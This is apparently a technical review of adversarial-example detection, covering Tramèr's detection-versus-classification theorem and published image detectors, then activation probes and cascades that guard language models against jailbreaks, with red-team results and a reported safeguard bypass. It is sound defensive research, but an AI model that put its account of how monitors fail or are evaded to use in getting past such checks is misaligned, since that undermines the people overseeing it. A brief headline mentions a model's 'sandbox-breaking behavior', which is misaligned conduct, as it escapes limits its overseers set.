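In practice, nobody can measure the distance to a neural network's decision boundary exactly, so the system runs ten steps of PGD on each CIFAR-10 input, with a radius of about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale, and rejects the input if the label changes. Chen and colleagues attacked each system in two ways, searching for small changes that trigger a rejection and for larger changes that get a wrong answer accepted. The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

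| System | Only clean rejections cost | Rejections cost 1 up to a change of 0.8 | Formula above, $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rejects low confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| One extra class (Sheikholeslami and colleagues) | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Adversarial training with radius check | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

A change of 0.8 is too small for an 8-bit image file to record, so the middle column matters only for an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network. But CCAT does just as badly in the last column, which also includes slightly larger changes. The radius check did best on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, with $t = 2$, it scored 0.133, worse than the 0.097 of a plain confidence threshold, because it rejected heavily changed images that the network could have labelled correctly.

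The scores for the extra class are identical in every column. Chen and colleagues measured robustness on 1,000 images, so the same 533 or so failed whatever the penalty for rejection, which suggests that the network hardly used its extra class. The training loss may explain this. One of its terms is the smaller of two losses, one for missing the true class and one for missing the extra class, and the gradient follows only the smaller one. If the extra class starts with a low score on altered images, nothing in that term raises it. This outcome is avoidable. In the previous table, the network with several extra classes had certified errors below clean error, which shows that it did reject some images.

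An extra class can also reject too many clean images. Training does not penalize the model for rejecting an altered image, so a heavier weight on altered images pushes clean ones into the extra class. In Laidlaw and Feizi's tests with $\ell^{(1)}$, raising this weight, λ, from 1/2 to 4 increased the share of rejected clean images from 3.7% to 45.3%. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved for two-class problems that an option to abstain can improve robustness only if performance on clean inputs gets worse, however one chooses the region to reject.

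### An extra class for outliers

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) used worst-case training for a different kind of extra class, made up of outliers, which are images that belong to none of the known classes. The attacker tries to make normal images look like outliers and outliers look normal. Here, the model should still classify an altered image of a cat as a cat, and an altered image of something unfamiliar as an outlier.

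An image generator produces the training outliers. For a class such as "screw", the method picks related words such as "nail" and adds descriptions of defects such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to real images of screws, and the generator removes the noise while steering the image towards one of those terms. A filter discards results that still look like normal screws. The network trains on ten-step PGD attacks against the real and generated images, and the score for the extra class measures how unusual an input is.

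Mirzaei and colleagues tested it on eleven datasets, mostly with one class as normal and the others as outliers. The average area under the curve was 0.84 on clean images and 0.64 under a 1,000-step PGD attack, with a budget of 8 for small images and 2 for large ones. The best of eight other methods reached 0.32 under attack, and several that did well on clean images fell almost to zero. The gain over those methods is large, but 0.64 is still closer to random guessing (0.5) than to a usable detector.

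Much of the benefit comes from the choice of outliers. Under attack, the area averaged 0.66 across six datasets with generated outliers, 0.37 with ImageNet photographs and 0.07 with random noise. Generated outliers did little better than ImageNet photographs on CIFAR-10 (0.70 against 0.69), but on CT scans of the head they raised the area from 0.01 to 0.69. ImageNet photographs resemble CIFAR-10 images but not CT scans, so a network trained on them learns little about what an unusual scan looks like.

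## Is detecting an adversarial example easier than classifying it correctly?

If computing time doesn't matter, a system that may reject inputs can withstand changes exactly twice as large as a classifier that must always answer. Florian Tramèr proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Most researchers had assumed that rejecting a suspicious input was much easier than finding its true label.

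The proof needs a strict definition of robust error with rejection. For a system $f$ that outputs either a label or a rejection, written $\bot$, it is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{rej}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\bigl\{f(x) \ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

$d$ is the distance between two inputs, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. An image counts as an error if the system misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if it accepts any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean version and gives it a wrong label.

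### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a system with rejection has a clean error of $\alpha$ and a robust error with rejection of $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the system on the input. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search every input within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that one.
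3. If there is none, guess.

The new classifier has a clean error of at most $\alpha$ and a robust error of at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. To see why, take an image $x$ on which the system is robust at $\varepsilon$, and a version $\hat{x}$ that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, because the clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ and the system accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

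$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so the system must give $x'$ the correct label as well. The classifier is therefore right about every image on which the system was robust.

Suppose the budget is 8 and a cat picture can change in only one direction. The system accepts the picture as a cat up to a change of 3, rejects it from 3 to 8.5, and accepts it as a dog beyond that. If an attacker moves the picture by 4, the system rejects it and searches within 4 of that point. This search covers changes from 0 to 8, where the system accepts the picture only as a cat. If the attacker moves it by 5, the search covers changes from 1 to 9 and may find a dog. The guarantee therefore ends at 4, half of the original budget.

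Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. To correct an error, the receiver chooses the nearest valid message, so it reads 010 as 000. This works only if a single bit was flipped. In Tramèr's construction, a clean image corresponds to a valid message and the attacker's change corresponds to the flipped bits.

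The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. No such distance exists for adversarial patches, which replace a small area anywhere in the image. Two copies of an image with patches in opposite corners are each one patch away from the original, but no single patch turns one copy into the other. Detecting patches could therefore be easier than classifying patched images by more than a factor of two.

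### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction is the radius check from the previous section. If a classifier withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$, rejecting every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of a class boundary gives a system that withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon$. The proof uses the point halfway between the clean image and the altered one. If the system accepts an altered image with a wrong label, the classifier gives that label to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it, including the halfway point. But the halfway point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of the clean image, so the classifier was not robust to changes of $\varepsilon/2$ on that image.

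The detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean image that lies too close to a boundary. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on record, from Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The construction would turn this network into a detector for changes of up to 16, but the detector would reject about 21% of all clean images even though the network labels them correctly.

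Building a classifier from a detector does not reduce accuracy on clean images, because the classifier copies the detector's answer whenever the detector gives one.

### What a detection result implies

Nobody can run the search in step 2 exactly. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon/2 = 4$, each of the 3,072 values has up to nine settings, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient search may find an accepted input, but it is not guaranteed to. The theorem is therefore useful for judging whether a reported detection result is plausible.

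Tramèr illustrates this with two imaginary CIFAR-10 defences. One is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4. The other may reject inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 8. By the theorem, the two results are equivalent apart from computing time. Most experts would have immediately doubted the first, because the best classifier at the time that was trained without extra real images reached about 79% at that budget. The second sounds more modest, and many detector papers reported similar results.

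Classifiers have improved since then. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports a network with 95.1% accuracy on clean images, 91.7% at a budget of 2 and 72.0% at a budget of 8, but gives no figure for 4. If accuracy falls faster as the budget grows, as these three points suggest, accuracy at 4 is between about 85% and 88%. A detector with 90% at a budget of 8 would still imply a new record, but by two to five points instead of eleven. A network trained specifically for a budget of 4 might narrow the gap further.

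With the option to reject, the same network in principle yields a detector with a robust accuracy of 85% to 88% at a budget of 8, compared with 72% for the network alone. Tramèr concluded that a detection option does not help robustness, "or at least, not much", which understates a gain of about 15 points. But the gain is hard to achieve in practice. The radius check of Chen and colleagues, which only approximates the exhaustive search and starts from a much less robust classifier, reached 57% at best.

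Impossibility results also carry over to detectors. If no classifier can achieve a certain robust error at distance $\varepsilon$, even with unlimited computation, no detector can achieve it at $2\varepsilon$. (Tramèr's paper prints $\varepsilon/2$ here, but the theorem gives $2\varepsilon$.) Earlier work had proved, for some artificial tasks, that robustness necessarily lowers clean accuracy or requires more training examples, and these limits apply to detectors at twice the distance. Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not carry over, because the construction that turns a detector into a classifier is itself hard to compute.

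### Does data limit robustness more than computing power?

An impractical classifier with record robustness is surprising only if researchers would not expect unlimited computing power to produce one. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so nobody doubts that robust classifiers can exist. Tramèr's construction shows more than that, because it needs no training examples beyond those the detector used. It also uses unlimited computing power only after training, when an input arrives.

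He offered two reasons to think that computing power alone would not help. First, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for the simple task of separating two bell-shaped clouds of points, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, whatever the computing power. Second, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its training images. The failures occur on new images, which suggests that the problem is too few examples rather than too little optimisation.

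Later experiments confirm that training data strongly affects robustness. Wu and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of epochs on different mixtures of real and computer-generated images. Its robust accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8 was 56.9% with only real images and 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one. For classifiers with provable robustness, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy.

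But the generated images weaken the argument as well as support it. They come from diffusion models, which learn to produce new images by removing noise, and Huang and colleagues note that the standard recipe trains these models without any additional real data. Robust accuracy rose by about 17 points with the same number of real images, so the computing power used to generate and train on millions of extra images did substitute for real data.

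The returns diminish quickly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

for a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images. $E$ is the part that no amount of scaling removes, and the other constants come from the fit. With good generated images, the most efficient way to spend more computing power is to raise $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. The previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. A network with less than a third of the parameters, trained on more images with the same computing budget, did about a point better.

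Their best network reached 73.71% after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that human-level accuracy, about 90%, would take 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Predicted accuracy also levels off near 90%, apparently because some attacks change what a picture shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network and could not reliably recognise the original class in 727 of them.

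All of this concerns computing power used in training. Tramèr's construction uses computing power after the input arrives. For that case, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a defence that keeps computing after it sees the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools and concerns generative tasks, so it doesn't show that image classifiers would gain, but it does rule out a general principle that such computing never helps.

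For a fair baseline, the check should therefore compare a detector trained on the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images with a classifier trained on the same images. The classifier that Huang and colleagues trained without generated images had 78.6% accuracy at a budget of 2 and 55.3% at 8. A detection result of 90% at 8 is still much higher than that baseline would lead us to expect.

### Fourteen published detectors

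Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Most of their designers had not reported robust error with rejection, so he estimated an upper limit by adding the share of clean images the detector rejects, the share of adversarial images it misses, and the classifier's ordinary error. The sum is an upper limit because it counts some images twice. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 a CIFAR-10 detector that rejected 20% of clean images and missed 19% of adaptive attacks, on a classifier with 5% error. These rates add up to 44%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 56%.

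Twelve of the 14 results implied a classifier better than the best one known at half the distance. The exceptions were a statistical test by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann and a method by Jha and colleagues that examines which parts of the input influenced the answer. The table shows both exceptions, Raghuram's detector, a detector by Miller, Wang and Kesidis, and the only two in the review that use an extra class or detector networks. L2 distances are on the unit scale.

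| Detector | Data | Distance | Implied robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Yin and colleagues, one detector per class | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
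| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8 of 255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2 of 255 | 30% | 55% |

The margins vary a lot. The extra class is only four points above the best classifier, and one ImageNet detector not in the table implied 7% against 5%. Raghuram's detector also had an MNIST result at an L2 distance of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed that distance can submit a different digit, so no detector could have passed a proper test.

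Most of these designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as worst-case figures. Some never claimed that their detector would stop every attack, so the review is harsher on them than on those who tried adaptive attacks. The review also had the benefit of hindsight, because Carlini and Wagner had broken the extra class four years earlier and the re-test of Yin's detectors had come out a year earlier. In the re-test, robust accuracy fell to 37% at an L-infinity budget of 8. Perturbations within that budget have an L2 size of at most about 1.7, and the table gives 90% at that distance.

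The same calculation applies to detectors outside the review. Gong and colleagues reported near-perfect detection on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, with a classifier that was right on 82.8% of clean images. That result implies a classifier with almost 83% robust accuracy at a budget of about 4 on the 0–255 scale. The best result that year at a budget of 8 was 45.8%. Gong and colleagues' own data contradicted the detection claim, since a budget of 0.03 includes all smaller changes and the detector caught 0.3% of attacks at 0.01.

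RADAR, the detector retrained on attacks against both networks, is a harder case because its designers did use adaptive attacks. At a budget of 16, the stronger of their two attacks succeeded 2% of the time on average, with 5% of clean images rejected. If the classifier gets at least 90% of clean images right, its robust accuracy with rejection is at least 83%. That implies a classifier with 83% robust accuracy at a budget of 8 without rejection, eight points above the record set by Wu and colleagues. Either RADAR contains the most robust image classifier yet, in a form that takes too much computation to run, or the attacks were too weak, as their falling success rates at larger budgets had already suggested.

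### Methods with proofs

A weak attack can't inflate robustness results that are proved. Tramèr compared the extra-class network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with the best certified classifier he knew of, by Zhang and colleagues, evaluated at half the perturbation budget.

| Budget for the extra class | Certified with the extra class | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37% | 39% |
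| 16 | 32% | 33% |

The two agree to within 3 points at both budgets, as we would expect from the theorem for two equally mature techniques. The extra class has the advantage of running quickly. Under the strict definition, the later network of Baharlouei and colleagues reaches at most 33.7% at a budget of 16, which is again close to the 33%. Its figure of 37.2%, which appears to break the pattern, does not use the strict definition.

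This agreement is weaker evidence for the theorem's practical use than it looks. With unlimited computing power, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget, so an impractical classifier with record certified accuracy would not be surprising. The agreement could also be chance, since it rests on only two pairs of numbers.

### Rejections that cost something

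The factor of two depends on rejections of altered images being free. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens if rejecting an image counts as an error whenever the change is no larger than some size $s$. For two-class problems, a system that rejects everything within $r$ of the boundary has a robust error no higher than that of the underlying classifier at distance

$$\max(s + r,\; \varepsilon - r)$$

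The first term covers small changes, which the system must label correctly, and the second covers large ones, which it may reject. They also proved that no better bound holds in general. The best radius makes the two terms equal, at $r = (\varepsilon - s)/2$. With a budget of 8, this gives:

| Rejection is an error up to a change of | Best rejection radius | Changes the classifier must resist |
|---|---|---|
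| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

The top row is Tramèr's result. The benefit of rejecting shrinks steadily as more rejections count as errors, and it disappears in the bottom row.

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a defence by combining the construction with transduction, in which the system receives the test images, possibly already altered, and trains on them without labels before answering. They proved that if the classes are far enough apart for transduction alone to handle changes of size $\varepsilon$, adding a rejection radius allows changes of up to $3\varepsilon$. The guarantee holds only if training finds a suitable classifier, which it may not.

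Their practical version rejected inputs that were within a quarter of the perturbation budget of a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8, robust accuracy was 44.8% with adversarial training alone, 63.4% with rejection added, and 73.9% with both rejection and transduction. The gain from rejection alone is doubtful, because in another of their tests an adversarially trained network with rejection reached only 45.8% under the same attack loss, and they don't explain the difference.

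Palumbo and colleagues also applied Tramèr's check to their result. They called 79% the theoretical upper bound on robust accuracy and took their lower figure of 73.9% as a sign that their tests were reliable. But 79% was only the best result at the time, and classifiers have since passed it. Tramèr's theorem also assumes a fixed detector, while theirs changes with every batch of test images, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a stronger attack exists.

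## Do probes on language-model activations have the same weakness?

AI companies now attach small classifiers, called probes, to the inner activations of their language models to catch harmful requests. These probes are similar to the detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to an image classifier, and they share its main weakness. A probe that catches nearly all known attacks may still miss attacks designed to evade it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that they had not tried adaptive attacks on their probes, and cited Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results to explain why such tests are necessary. But attackers of language models are usually in a worse position than the image attackers of 2017.

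### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of activations for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token. A linear probe multiplies the activations $a_t$ of token $t$ by learned weights $\theta$ and adds up the results, which gives one score per token:

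$$s_t = \theta^\top a_t$$

A probe's designer has to choose which layers' activations it reads. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of Llama's 80 because an early version of the probe did best there. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also used a middle layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, concatenated the activations of every layer of Anthropic's model Claude and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through.

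The designer also has to turn many token scores into one decision. Suppose the threshold is 0 and most tokens score −2. One prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful request of ten tokens, each scoring 6. Another prompt is harmless but has one token that scores 6.

| Pooling rule | Prompt with harmful request | Harmless prompt with stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.92, accepted | −1.99, accepted |
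| Highest token | 6, flagged | 6, flagged |
| Highest mean of any ten tokens in a row | 6, flagged | −1.2, accepted |

An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It has one set of weights, $\theta_v$, for the score and another, $\theta_q$, for how much each token counts:

$$\sum_t \frac{e^{\theta_q^\top a_t}}{\sum_u e^{\theta_q^\top a_u}}\; \theta_v^\top a_t$$

On Llama, this takes 16,384 weights. McKenzie and colleagues found it slightly better than the mean on unfamiliar data. Kramár and colleagues combined the two ideas in their chosen probe, which takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

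Anthropic's probe has to produce scores while the model is still writing, although each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless question, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that question a high score too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's loss by the exponential of its averaged score. If the average is −4 in the harmless opening and 4 in the harmful part, a position in the harmful part counts about 3,000 times as much as one in the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any false alarm.

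Some designs change the text instead. A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, such as whether the prompt asks for dangerous biological information, and uses only the last token's activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a way to do this without a separate run of the model, using a temporary branch of its stored computation so that the added text does not affect its reply.

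Language models write much of the training data for these probes. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for everyday and high-stakes requests, where "high-stakes" means that a bad answer could cause serious harm. Their first attempts produced requests with giveaway words, so they removed examples that a simple word count could classify. Anthropic trained its 2025 probes on about 70,000 prompts. Half of them sought information about biological weapons, and many were rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards).

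### Compared with Metzen's detector

| | Metzen's detector | Language-model probes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored network | Image classifier, weights frozen | Language model, weights frozen |
| Input | Feature maps at one depth | Token activations at one layer or all |
| Detecting part | Small convolutional network | One or two sets of weights, sometimes after a small network |
| What it flags | Traces of an alteration | Harmful content, altered or not |
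| Examples to reject | One attack, run on every training image | Harmful requests, some in the style of known jailbreaks |
| Training on attacks aimed at the detector | Yes, in the hardened version | Not in the published recipes |
| After a flag | A person takes over | Refusal, or a check by a stronger model |

The detectors differ most importantly in what they flag. An adversarial image succeeds by making the classifier mislabel it, but a harmful request succeeds only if the language model interprets it well enough to answer, so the activations should contain some trace of its meaning. A probe may still miss that trace. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out that reading a property from activations does not show that the model uses that signal, or that detection is robust. Li and Li gave up their first image detector for a similar reason.

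### Cost and false alarms

Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 8-billion-parameter model uses about 16 billion. The probe had an average area under the curve above 0.91 on data unlike its training data, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 43 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

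A cascade makes those false alarms acceptable by sending flagged conversations to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. In Anthropic's system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two make different mistakes, so the combination did better than either alone. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

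In a month-long trial on real traffic, the cascade would have refused 0.05% of requests. Even if all of those requests were harmless, the false positive rate would be far lower than any of the image detectors achieved against strong attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, but their rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate versions without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe therefore saved computing power but did not reduce refusals. On its own, it also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

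Google's cascade uses the probe for clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of the prompts to Flash gave a lower error than sending all of them, although the error bars overlap, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. Kramár and colleagues say their findings shaped the probes now running in Gemini.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on kinds of input missing from the training data, including prompts of up to a million tokens. The upper rows of the table show the share of harmless prompts the probes flagged, and the lower rows show the share of attacks they missed.

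| Test inputs | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
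| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Newly written jailbreaks, missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Better pooling solved the problem of long prompts without training on long examples, which would have been 22 times as expensive. It did little against the newly written jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each of those once and did not try again if the probe caught it, so a persistent attacker should succeed more than 42% of the time. In Kramár and colleagues' results, one probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro, although they write that it outperformed all the language models.

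*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also found that whether a probe or a dedicated guard model does better depends on the kind of attack. At a 3.7% false positive rate, a probe caught 30.6 percentage points more jailbreaks than the guard model, but it caught only 64.7% of plainly harmful requests, while the guard model caught 97.4%.

Probes can also learn the wrong thing, as the MNIST detector did when it relied on black border pixels. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes meant to detect hidden instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The standard probe flagged a median of 80% of matching conversations that contained no attack. Adding such conversations to the training data as harmless examples cut this to 17%, and the probe still flagged nearly all plain-text attacks.

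Updating the language model causes a failure that is harder to notice. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept the probes fixed while the underlying model changed. The area under the curve hardly moved, but the false positive rate at the old threshold did, so monitoring only the area would miss most of the failures. Resetting the threshold on trusted harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

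### What outside testers found

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
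|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt first generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The system with the probe has the lowest vulnerability rate, and nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But one vulnerability is too few for a firm comparison. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none almost half the time. Still, adding the probe did not obviously weaken the system.

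These tests are much stronger evidence than a score on stored attacks, because the testers could change their approach after every refusal. But the results still depended on who took part. With substantial effort, experts outside the programme found jailbreaks that worked across the questions against the cascade without a probe. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers also found a range of vulnerabilities in earlier classifiers, some of them after deployment.

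### What is different about text

Text attacks have no perturbation budget. An attacker can rewrite a request completely as long as the model still gives a useful answer, so nobody can define a small region around a request and prove that it contains no successful attack. Robust error with rejection and Tramèr's factor of two therefore have no direct counterpart for text.

The need for a useful answer limits attackers instead. One jailbreak of the earlier system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This loss plays a similar role to distortion in images, but it varies a lot between jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find ones that reduce accuracy less.

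Most attackers also can't see the model's weights or the probe's, so they can't compute gradients, and they learn only whether the system answered. The exception is when a company serves a public model with a private probe. Attackers would then know the model but not the probe, which was enough for Carlini and Wagner to evade Metzen's detector. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need to evade the probe, because they can run the model without it.

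Someone testing attacks on a hosted language model leaves a record, whereas an image attacker can prepare an adversarial example in private. Testers of Anthropic's latest cascade made about 114 attempts an hour, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. An ordinary account that triggered the safeguards this often would stand out to anyone monitoring it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found and disrupted over eight months and then used to improve its safeguards. Attackers can open new accounts, so monitoring makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

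### Known attacks and new ones

As in 2017, a high score against stored attacks is weak evidence of how well a probe will work against an attacker who adapts. Adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences for language models, and Kramár and colleagues say that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Claude Fable 5 is a practical example, although Anthropic does not say whether the classifiers involved were probes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards within three days of its release. The company said the method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and government testers called the safeguards extremely strong.

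The 99% score, like those of the first image detectors, was measured against a known attack. It shows that Anthropic fixed one weakness, but the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would get only those requests through. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong.

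### Several layers

A probe doesn't have to stop every attack if other safeguards catch what it misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. An attacker who adapts will look for requests that both layers miss, so the real figure is probably higher. A cascade gives less protection than two independent checks, because a request that the probe accepts never reaches the stronger classifier.

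A layer that checks every conversation avoids this problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation was potentially harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so harm that both overlook doesn't count as a miss. Since June 2026, the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It runs after the response, so it can help Anthropic find and close an account but cannot stop the first harmful answer.
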